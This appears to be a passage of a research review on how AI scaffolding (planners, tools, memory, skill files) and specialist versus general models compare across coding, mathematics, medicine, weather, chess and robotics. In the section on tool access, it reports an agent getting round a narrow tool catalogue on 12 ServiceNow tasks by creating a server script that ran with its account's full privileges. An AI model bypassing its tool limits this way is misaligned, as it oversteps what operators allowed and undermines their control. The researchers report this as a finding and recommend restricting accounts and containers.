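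*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) compares chain-of-thought prompts to the hand-crafted features of early machine learning. The evidence across model generations varies by model family. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested five ways of prompting on 218 Python programming tasks, using an older and a newer model from each of three families. The newer GPT model gained less from structured prompts than the older one, or did worse with them. Qwen's newer model still benefited substantially from examples, and the Mistral results were mixed. The two Qwen models are the same size, but the newer Mistral model is far larger than the older one, so some of the apparent decline in the value of prompting techniques may be due to size. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

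The software engineer Dan Luu tried 26 testing instructions and some popular ready-made testing guides on current coding agents writing an implementation of the compression format Zstd. Zmiev reports that agents with no additional instructions did well above average, and that agents given the popular guides did worse than those given none. This is a reason not to adopt a guide just because it is popular. Some of the instructions may still have helped, since "well above average" doesn't mean best, and one programming project can't show how the effect changes between model generations.

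Rodionov found an instruction that still helped much newer models. The instruction was for an agent playing the ARC-AGI-3 games to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A small script then restated the goal and prompted the agent to continue. Average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four configurations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The instruction changes when the agent stops and restarts, but gives no advice about reasoning. The agents also used more computation, which may account for some of the gain.

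### A planner for a model that can plan

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a fixed workflow on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, which companies use to manage IT requests, software projects and business records. The single agent wrote commands and short programs in a terminal. In the workflow, a planner explored the system and wrote a plan, and an executor carried it out. The planner and executor had the same model and tools as the single agent.

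| Model | Single agent | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% at $0.56 per task | 74.8% at $0.80 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% at $1.22 per task | 78.8% at $1.41 per task |

Adding a planner raised the success rate of Sonnet, the weaker model, by 2.1 points, equivalent to preventing about 8% of the single agent's failures. The equivalent figure for Opus is below 1%, so its higher starting score doesn't explain the smaller gain. Bechard and colleagues conclude that Opus had learned to do the planning itself. That is plausible, but each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so Sonnet's gain could be due to chance.

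The strongest evidence for the planner comes from ERPNext, where Sonnet gained 6.8 points. Many of the additional successes were on hard tasks that required several linked records. The planner looked up how the database defined its fields before the executor changed anything, and a single agent that explored and acted at the same time was more likely to miss those details. Opus gained 2.9 points on ERPNext but lost 4.1 on GitLab.

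If we take the averages at face value, adding the planner to Sonnet cost about $11 for each extra task completed. Replacing Sonnet with Opus, without the planner, cost about the same per extra task. Adding the planner to Opus cost $190 per extra task.

*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) found that no architecture consistently did best on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source Python projects. It examined 178 entries that used 80 approaches, ranging from pipelines with every step fixed in advance to groups of agents that chose their own steps. The company nFactorial started with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, fixing it and analysing the result, which solved 25.8% of the problems in the benchmark's Verified set. In its later entries, the agent decided what to do next.

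However, AgentScope, the best entry built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept three fixed stages, with one agent each for reproducing, fixing and testing. It solved 63.4% of the Verified problems, but the stages may account for only part of that score, because it also used a second, specially trained model to choose among several attempts. By mid-2025 an Anthropic entry that used only Claude 4 Opus had reached 73.2%, two points behind the leader, which combined four models.

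### Nearly bare coding agents

Mini-SWE-agent gives a model a command line and little else, so it is a useful baseline for judging full coding products. According to Zmiev, it matched or outperformed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on the DeepSWE benchmark.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in published SWE-bench results. OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. The trend reversed in their own tests on more open-ended work, such as producing a whole software repository, where only sufficiently capable models could make good use of the product-level scaffold OpenCode.

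They then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them on repository generation. Tools built for reading and editing files gave some of the most stable improvements, as did subagents designed for repository generation tasks, such as comparing the behaviour of two programs. Subagents with general software roles, such as requirements analysis and architecture design, could make the results worse. A combination of parts raised scores by 7.4 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

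These gains may be larger than a company would see in normal use, because Hu and colleagues ran every model with reasoning switched off. A planning list or a reviewing subagent then provides some of the planning and checking that the model would otherwise do itself.

### Memory and the limits of intelligence

Some of a scaffold's memory code compensates for a limited context window, for example by automatically compressing the agent's history. Hu and colleagues found that this compression could hurt repository generation. It should also become less necessary as models handle long contexts better.

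Other memories hold facts that a model can't work out in advance, however intelligent it is. Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet a directory for keeping notes between tasks. On ServiceNow, the notes raised its success rate by 3.4 points and cut the average cost per task from $0.78 to $0.44, because the agent no longer had to rediscover how the system worked. On ERPNext, they raised its success rate by 5.3 points. In one note, the agent recorded that a setting whose name suggests sales orders are required actually allows invoices without them.

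The notes helped little on GitLab, whose interface was probably already in the model's training data. Their value therefore depends on how unfamiliar a system is to the model, and every company has procedures and quirks that aren't in any training data. People gave Sonnet an empty directory and permission to write in it, but Sonnet chose what to record.

Official documentation was a less reliable substitute. Access to it raised Sonnet's success by 4.7 points on ERPNext, where each page explained one kind of record and how to create it. On ServiceNow it lowered success by 6.3 points, because the agent spent much of its effort reading reference pages that didn't say which method to use.

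Stronger models may also get more out of experience. Rodionov let agents work through seven tutorial mazes before a harder one. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents using GPT-5.5 but raised those of agents using GPT-5.6-sol at one reasoning setting. At GPT-5.6-sol's highest setting, the effects were small and mixed. At least in this case, a record of past work became more useful with a better model, which is the opposite of the forecast for scaffolds as a whole.

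### A tool catalogue that held models back

The difference between good and bad scaffolding is clearest in tools. Bechard and colleagues compared the terminal agent with one that could act only through ready-made tools, each written for a particular operation. They ran both agents with six models.

| Model | Tool catalogue | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.4% | 46.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 31.9% | 54.5% |
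| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 78.7% |

The success rate rises by 33 percentage points from Gemma to Opus with the terminal, but by only 16 with the tool catalogue. This resembles Sutton's picture of a hand-built system that levels off while a more general one keeps improving. The catalogue had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, and a better model still lacks those tools. Even on the tasks that the catalogue did cover, Sonnet completed 51.6% with it and 72.7% with the terminal, because many of the catalogue's tools let the agent fill in only some of a record's fields.

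Bechard and colleagues replaced the catalogue with a single tool that could send any request to the platform's programming interface. Sonnet then completed 73.5% of tasks at $0.15 each, and Opus completed 79.2% at $0.25. With Opus, the single-tool agent succeeded slightly more often than the terminal agent and cost about a fifth as much. Replacing the catalogue had a much larger effect than adding a planner.

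Some tasks still needed a browser. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, but the terminal agent failed at this every time because the feature depends on information stored in a browser session. An agent with a browser succeeded in 95% of attempts. When Bechard and colleagues gave one agent both a terminal and a browser, Opus improved from 79.1% to 83.0% on ServiceNow, while Sonnet fell from 73.6% to 72.1%. Sonnet often used the browser for work that was easier in the terminal, so having both helped only a model that could choose well between them.

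### What 28.2% and 0.6% measure

In Exgentic, an IBM evaluation, Bandel and colleagues compared five agent architectures and five models on six benchmarks. According to the blog post *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), the choice of model explained 28.2% of the variance in agents' performance, and the choice of architecture explained 0.6%. Rodionov notes that the results also show that architecture still matters for a given model, although these widely repeated figures seem to show that scaffolds hardly matter.

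Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. A decomposition divides it among possible causes, and the shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose to compare. In the invented examples below, two models each run in two scaffolds.

| Scaffolds | Weaker model's scores | Stronger model's scores | Share due to model | Share due to scaffold | Share due to the pairing |
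|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly alike | 30 and 32 | 70 and 72 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| With and without file access | 30 and 0 | 70 and 40 | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Each suits a different model | 30 and 50 | 70 and 50 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, the scaffold appears to explain nothing because its effects on the two models cancel out. But an engineer who picks the wrong scaffold for either model still loses 20 points.

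Exgentic's five architectures included Claude Code, OpenAI's basic agent and two versions of ReAct, a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and acting. All five were general-purpose, and Bandel and colleagues did not customise how they solved each benchmark. The 0.6% is therefore good evidence that choosing among such agents makes little difference on average, but it doesn't measure what a scaffold written for one job would add. The agents also began each task without memories of earlier ones, so the test left out the advantage that Sonnet gained from its notes.

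Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a decomposition to ask whether different scaffolds rank models in the same order. They analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. If *V*ₘ is the variance due to lasting differences between models and *V*ₘₛ the variance due to the pairing of model and scaffold, their measure of agreement approaches

*V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₛ)

as the number of tasks grows. It would be 0.5 for the last row of the table, and 1 if every scaffold preserved the differences between models. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks, so on some of them a change of scaffold could easily change which model looked best.

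Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because the main source of uncertainty is the small number of scaffolds tried. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates of agreement are also rough.

Published results for SWE-bench Verified suggest that scaffolds matter far more than the 0.6% figure implies. Hu and colleagues found that the best and worst scaffolds for the same model differed by 19.4 points, nearly as much as the 22.8 points between Claude models in the same scaffold. But comparing the best with the worst exaggerates how much a typical choice of scaffold matters, and the competitors did not have to use equal amounts of computation.

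### Scaffolds that models write

A model can write the scaffold instead of an engineer. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, had a second model revise agents' scaffolds after each batch of tasks. The second model read the records of those tasks and then changed the agent's prompts, memories or skill files, which are written procedures that the agent can open when it needs them. The agent's weights stayed the same.

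Writing these updates took surprisingly little ability. Updates by Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the study, helped about as much as those by Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, Opus kept failing because it left out a filter. Both models wrote essentially the same procedure for including it, and Opus solved the task with either version.

The benefit depended much more on the model using the updates. On SWE-bench Verified, the best updates added 19.3 points for the mid-range Qwen3-235B, but only 2.6 for Opus and 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B. Opus had fewer failures left to prevent. Qwen3-32B had many failures to prevent, but it opened the skill files only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models, and often strayed from the instructions when it did.

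A simple formula captures both effects. Let *b* be the share of tasks a model completes alone, *q* the share of its failures that the added procedure could prevent, and *f* the chance that the model follows the procedure. The gain is then

(1 − *b*)*qf*

Suppose *q* is 0.3 for every model. A weak model with *b* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.25 gains about 7 points, a middling one with *b* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.9 gains about 16, and a strong one with *b* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.96 gains about 6. The gain therefore grows from the weak model to the middling one, and the forecast of shrinking gains holds only after that.

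On a harder benchmark, *b* is lower for every model, so the largest gains shift to stronger models. That would explain why elaborate scaffolds help strong models only a little on routine repairs but more on open-ended programming. It also fits the earlier turning point near 45% and the finding that only strong models gained from automatically designed teams on advanced mathematics.

How developers train a model to follow instructions can affect *f* as much as the model's general ability does. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B, a strong reasoning model, scored 17 points higher with a strict scaffold than with a more balanced one, but that the strict scaffold lowered the score of the chat model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

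### When the scaffold becomes part of the model

Developers also train models on work done inside a particular scaffold. Martinez and Franch describe one example, SWE-agent-LM-32B, which is a Qwen 2.5 model fine-tuned on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in the SWE-agent scaffold. A model trained this way learns the scaffold's commands and conventions as well as programming.

This makes it hard to say how much of a result is due to the model. Suppose a model scores 60 in the scaffold it trained in and 45 in a simpler one. The 15-point gap might mean that the first scaffold is better designed, or only that the model was trained to use its commands. A developer could find out by training a second copy in the simpler scaffold and testing each copy in both scaffolds. If each copy does best in the scaffold it trained in, familiarity matters more than design. Without such a test, a company that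 removes a scaffold and sees its agent get worse can't conclude that the model needs the structure.

Prompts to reason step by step have lost the most value, because developers now train models to reason without them. Planning scaffolds also seem to be losing value, though the evidence from Sonnet and Opus is thin, and a workflow designed for a demanding task can still help. Memory is shifting from instructions people write to notes agents keep, and it remains valuable wherever a job depends on local facts.

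Access to tools is becoming infrastructure. A general interface can replace a large catalogue of tools, but somebody still has to provide it and decide what the agent may do with it. Bechard and colleagues found that a narrow catalogue was a poor way to limit an agent. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent worked around its missing tools by creating a script that ran on the company's server with all the privileges of its account. They recommend restricting the account instead, and running the agent in a container that can connect only to the platform it needs.

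## Have general models overtaken specialist ones in the same field?

Developers can specialise the scaffold around a model or train the model itself on one field's problems, and the strongest specialist systems usually do both. General models have overtaken these systems in programming contests, competition mathematics and most tests of financial and medical text. Specialist systems still lead in protein structure, weather forecasting and chess. In driving and robotics, general and specialist systems are merging.

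### The strategy behind o1-ioi

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the cleanest comparison, between a model with a hand-designed contest strategy and a later model without one. The contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which school students write programs to solve six problems. Each problem has several subtasks, and a program earns points for every subtask whose hidden tests it passes. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

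OpenAI first trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming, which produced o1-ioi. Its engineers then wrote a procedure for turning thousands of attempts into 50 submissions:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate statement for each.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs per subtask.
3. The model also wrote small programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. The engineers kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
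4. Programs that gave identical outputs on all 256 inputs went into one cluster. Correct programs have to agree with each other, whereas wrong ones often go wrong in different ways.
5. A formula ranked the clusters, using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests. The engineers tuned its weights by replaying earlier olympiads.
6. The system submitted the best program from the best cluster, moving round the subtasks from the hardest. Once it had solved a subtask, it threw out programs for harder versions that disagreed with the solution.

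o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. It had generated much better programs than the ones it selected, and the selection procedure recovered just over a quarter of the 206 points lost to the submission limit.

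OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems, without splitting them into parts. The model made 1,024 attempts at each, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. It scored 396. In its reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program that was easy to get right and compared its outputs with those of its faster solution. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, whereas engineers had built a version of this cross-checking by hand for o1-ioi.

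Ratings on the contest website CodeForces show how much each part of the older system, o1-ioi, contributed. The original o1 had a rating of 1673, and extra training on programming raised it to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the sample tests raised it to 2092, and the rest of the procedure brought it to 2214. The simple test filter added more than twice as many points as the rest of the procedure. An early version of o3 reached 2724. By the usual Elo formula, a player with that lead over o1-ioi should win about 95% of the time.

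But o3 also had more training than o1-ioi, and OpenAI reported no run of o3 with the old strategy. The study shows that a better model made up for losing the strategy, but not whether the strategy would have improved the better model's results. People also chose the rule of submitting the longest attempts, although it contains no knowledge of programming.

### Specialists come back, briefly

OpenAI continued to compete without contest-specific models. At IOI 2025 it entered an ensemble of general reasoning models and ranked sixth against 330 human contestants. The strongest model in the ensemble had just won gold at the mathematics olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. At the university-level ICPC finals that September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. Willison (2025)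 quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad saying that the system chose its submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2026, OpenAI did use what one of its researchers called a small harness, for spending more computation on each problem. Its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human (The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*).

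In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA put a newer general model inside a hand-designed procedure, a combination OpenAI had not tried. The procedure used sampling, clustering, ranking and round-robin submission, much as o1-ioi had, and brought gpt-oss-120b to a gold-medal score at IOI 2025, which the model could not reach alone.

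The same group then specialised the model too. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of NVIDIA's general models on worked solutions to contest problems, producing the small Nano-CC and the large Ultra-CC. At contest time, each model writes up to 200 programs per round, and a selection rule picks the 10 that differ most from one another to submit. Their scores go into the prompt for the next round. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions.

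| Contest | System | Built for contests? | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | Yes | 213 |
| IOI 2024 | o3 | No | 396 |
| IOI 2025 | Nano-CC | Yes | 468 |
| IOI 2025 | Ultra-CC | Yes | 502 |
| IOI 2026 | Ultra-CC, during the contest | Yes | 535 |
| IOI 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, in a standard coding agent | No | 600 |

Ultra-CC scored 37 points more than the best human contestant at IOI 2026. The team had added several features for that contest, but five later runs with the standard procedure averaged 522 and ranged from 495 to 546, so those features may not have helped.

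The last row comes from the testing company Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), which gives general models the problems inside OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, without internet access or feedback on submissions. By 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had perfect scores on three years of problems, at an average cost of $5.31 and $6.50 per test respectively. Vals AI included the 2026 problems to rule out memorisation, because they were published after the models had been trained. NVIDIA's system, which had used up to 760 of the company's newest processors and received scored feedback on every submission, was ahead for less than three months.

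Training on contest problems helped the small model, Nano, far more than the large one, Ultra. With a single attempt at IOI 2025, Nano went from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points by imitating worked solutions, and reinforcement learning added another 1.8 percentage points. Ultra gained 5.2 percentage points, from 45.5%. Part of the difference arises because both models imitated DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model that scores 55.3%, so Ultra had relatively little to gain from its solutions. When Ficek and colleagues switched to solutions from GLM-5.2, a general model that scores 66.0%, Ultra-CC reached 59.4%. In each case the specialist still scored below the general model it imitated on single attempts, and it outscored human contestants only with a great deal of search.

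### From proofs in Lean to proofs in English

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind entered two specialist systems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem by combining a language model, which suggests extra points and lines to draw, with a program that deduces what follows from them. AlphaProof, which attempted the other problems, couples a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and writes its proofs in Lean (Google DeepMind, 2024). Lean checks each step the model proposes, and training reinforces the steps that lead to a finished proof.

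Few mathematicians write in Lean, so AlphaProof had little existing material to train on. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how DeepMind had a model translate ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. For a hard olympiad problem, the system also generated variants of that problem and trained on them until it could solve the original. Training on variants of a single problem produces about as narrow a specialist as possible, but the procedure is the same for any problem.

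The pair scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. They needed several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later Google DeepMind (2025) entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. It scored 35. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reported that OpenAI's general model also scored 35. The general models' proofs in English needed human graders and lacked the guarantee of correctness that Lean can give a formal proof.

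In July 2026 dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, became the first AI to earn all 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also did. An investor then gave the problems to four more systems, and all of them scored 42 (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026). Three were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, a startup that specialises in mathematics. Because they all got full marks, these scores can't be used to rank the specialist against the general models.

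FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of benchmarks, was meant to last longer, and its hardest tier consists of research-level problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on that tier. OpenAI sells the same model for filling in forms and fixing software. On 12 September 2026, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated.

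Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AIs on 68 open problems posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Every answer has to be a proof in Lean, so a specialist prover could in principle still do better than the general models on this test.

General agents are now good at Lean as well. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of translating advanced mathematics into Lean, compares a proving loop written for the benchmark with Claude Code, which most people use for ordinary programming. On 20 problems, only Claude Code succeeded, at a median cost of $56 against the loop's $120. In 18 of these, both systems followed the same mathematical plan, but the loop stopped with one or two gaps left. The cost comparison covers only problems that Claude Code won, and its costs may look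 worse on those it failed. Claude Code also relied heavily on the benchmark's own tools for running and searching Lean.

Specialist provers may survive as tools for general agents. *AIProver* (2026) packages a model fine-tuned for Lean as a skill that Claude Code or Codex can call. The general agent plans, breaks up the problem and judges the result, while the specialist writes the Lean code. Two years earlier, the language model was a component of a specialist system, AlphaProof.

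### Finance and medicine

Bloomberg's BloombergGPT, from March 2023, was the best-known attempt to build a language model for one profession. It had 50 billion parameters, and slightly more than half of its training text came from financial documents. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan compared it with GPT-4, which had no special financial training. On questions about the figures in company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better than GPT-4 at picking out the names of people and companies in financial text, but a much older type of statistical model, trained on labelled examples of that task alone, beat both.

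GPT-4 was much stronger in almost every subject, so the comparison shows that Bloomberg's choice of text helped less than a single year of general progress, not that financial text was useless. A general model can use a database to get information that a bank has and OpenAI doesn't, such as this morning's prices.

In medicine, too, general models overtook a specialist one, first with an elaborate prompting procedure and then without it. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model trained further on medical questions, scored 86.5% in May 2023 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American licensing exam. That November, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with the general model GPT-4 and a procedure called Medprompt, which finds similar solved questions, has the model write out reasoning for them, and takes a vote over several runs with the answer options in different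 orders. A year later the same group reported 96.0% for o1-preview without Medprompt. Giving o1-preview solved examples made its answers worse.

Small medical models are still useful. Google's MedGemma, released in 2025 with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.7% on the same exam, and a hospital can run it on its own machines.

Exam results are a poor guide to how well a model will work in a hospital, though. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a sepsis warning tool from the medical software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation but did far worse in hospitals, where it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that most systems for predicting what will happen to individual people use decades-old statistical methods and a handful of hand-picked inputs.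 General language models have hardly begun to compete at these tasks, and in medicine they would need to be shown to work on real patients.

### Proteins, weather and chess

The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to grouping programs for protein folding, chess and translation under one name, as if a single technology could do all three. Translation has moved towards general models. At the WMT evaluation in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners for 9 of 11 language pairs. Programs for protein folding and chess remain separate technologies.

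AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In the field's blind test in 2020, it had a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of its rivals. DeepMind had built in a lot of knowledge about geometry and evolution, but newer models have less of this built in. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, dropped the parts of the network that guaranteed consistent treatment of rotations, and Apple's SimpleFold, from September 2025, came close to the leading programs using mostly standard transformer layers. SimpleFold still depended on earlier specialist models, because it was trained largely on structures they had predicted. Sutton's lesson seems to apply among the specialist models in this field, without a general language model taking over.

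In weather forecasting, learned models have outperformed models built from physics on most measures. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records and in 2023 beat the leading European physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures, producing a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Its successor, GenCast, beat the European forecasting centre's ensemble of forecasts on 97% of measures in 2024. In February 2025 the centre began running its own learned model alongside the physical one. The weather records used to train these systems are partly the output of physical models, which fill in the atmosphere between measurements. Microsoft's Aurora, also from 2025, is more general, but only within environmental forecasting. Microsoft trained it on many kinds of atmospheric data and then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical storms.

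Chess has the widest measured gap between general and specialist models. Kaggle held a tournament for general language models in August 2025, and o3 won it. Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, put its strength at about 1200 Elo, the level of a casual player, while Stockfish is above 3,500 on the lists that rank chess programs. That result is over a year old and newer models probably play much better, but they are still far behind Stockfish. The type of network doesn't explain the gap. DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's judgement of positions, and in 2024 it played blitz at grandmaster level against people online without any search. A general agent with a terminal can also install Stockfish, which is enough for a user who just wants the best move.

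These specialists all support Sutton's lesson, since each relies on large-scale learning or search and overtook systems with more built-in human knowledge. They count against a different claim, that one model will end up doing everything.

### Cars and robots

Driverless cars are a success for specialist models. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) assumes that they are safer than human drivers. In October 2024 Waymo published an experiment called EMMA, which adapted the general model Gemini to drive from camera images. EMMA planned routes well, but it could handle only a few frames at a time, did not use laser or radar sensors, and needed too much computation for a car. In late 2025 Waymo described a compromise. It trains large models that draw on Gemini's knowledge of the world, then trains small models to imitate them, and only the small ones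 run in the car. Since February 2026 Waymo has also had a driving simulator based on Genie 3, a general model that generates interactive scenes.

A 2023 robotics project tested breadth more directly. Google DeepMind and more than 30 other laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot and trained one model on them. Where a laboratory had little data, the shared model succeeded about 50% more often than the method that laboratory had developed for its own robot. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the shared model had no advantage until the researchers used a much larger network. This fits Welling's trade-off, with the other laboratories' recordings providing the extra examples.

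Training on web data also helps robot models. RT-2, trained on both web data and robot recordings, succeeded at 62% of unfamiliar tasks in 2023, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned from robots alone. The startup Physical Intelligence built its first robot model, π0, by attaching a small network for movement to a general model of images and text, so whether to call π0 a specialist is mostly a matter of preference.

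### Why the fields differ

Checkable answers help explain why general models do well at programming and mathematics, because they make it possible to train models by reward. But answers are just as checkable in the specialists' fields. A chess game has a winner, a weather forecast can be compared with the temperature recorded the next day, and a laboratory can measure a protein. A lack of checkable answers therefore can't explain why general models do less well in those fields.

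The form of the data explains more. Contest problems, proofs and medical exams are all text, and language models are trained on a great deal of similar text. GraphCast describes the state of the atmosphere at one moment with 227 numbers at each of about 1.04 million points on the globe, or about 236 million numbers in total. At one token per number, a single moment would fill a million-token context window about 236 times. A general model would have to take in such data some other way, and its training on text would help very little.

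Speed is the other barrier. π0 can send a robot 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces only two tokens in that time. On a motorway, a car travels about 15 metres during a half-second delay. Faster chips will relax these limits, but specialists can use them too, and a small network built for one job will generally still react sooner than a large general one.

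Checkability also matters a great deal in judging how far to trust general models' apparent wins. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their evaluation, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. No specialist program writes good research papers either. Open-ended work often has no specialist model to overtake, only human specialists, and no score to settle who is ahead. General models have beaten BloombergGPT at reading company reports, but it is much harder to find out whether they give better investment advice than an experienced analyst.

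### Extra training and the meaning of "general"

Many of the systems here started as general models and were then trained on one field, so a workable way to classify them is by what else the finished model can do. OpenAI's olympiad model won gold in mathematics and led the programming ensemble with the same weights, so it counts as general. Med-PaLM 2 and o1-ioi were separate copies of general models, each trained for one kind of work, so they count as specialists.

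A specialised copy of a general model goes out of date when the general model does. NVIDIA can repeat its recipe on each new base model, but it has to pay for training again, and Ultra's first gain of 5.2 points suggests that the improvement can be small when the base is already strong. Sometimes there is no improvement. In 2024 Daniel Jeong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon compared medical language models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each. The medical version was clearly better in 12% of comparisons, clearly worse in 38% and tied in the rest. Earlier studies had often given both models a prompt that suited the medical one.

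General models also get a good deal of specialist training. OpenAI rewarded o3 for solving programming problems, which is how it learned to check its own code. Results vary by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A laboratory that wanted to lead in tax law could commission thousands of tax problems with checkable answers and train its main model on them. That model might then beat tax software built by specialists, largely because of the problems accountants had written for it.

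## What the dispute implies for one model or many agents

Someone who asks whether future AI will be one model or many agents could be counting sets of trained weights, running instances of those weights, or owners, meaning the people and organisations whose aims the agents serve. These counts can differ widely for the same system, which might have one set of weights and thousands of running instances.

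| System | Sets of weights | Running instances | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon taking an olympiad test in a coding agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The OpenAI group that solved Navier–Stokes | 1, later replaced by a newer version | about 10,000 | 1 |
| A coding product that pairs a Claude model with a GPT model, as Devin can | 2 | 2 or more | 1 |
| Trading agents of rival firms | 1 or more | many | many |

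Rival firms can run their agents on the same model, so agents with different owners may share one set of weights. A single owner can also use models from several developers.

The bitter lesson bears mainly on how many sets of weights there are. If general training keeps beating specialised training, companies will need fewer specialist models. The lesson also bears on how the instances are organised, because a trained orchestrator can replace a person who writes their job descriptions. It has much less bearing on how many owners there are, which depends on markets and law.

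Suppose two towns face each other across a river. If one raises its flood wall, it avoids $3 million of damage but pushes water onto the other town, which loses $5 million. Each town is $3 million better off raising its wall whatever its neighbour does, so an agent that serves only one town will recommend raising that town's wall. If both towns follow this advice, each ends up $2 million worse off than if neither had. The two agents might be copies of the same model, and a cleverer model would give the same advice unless the towns could make a binding agreement. An agent working for a river authority that answered to both towns would recommend raising neither wall.

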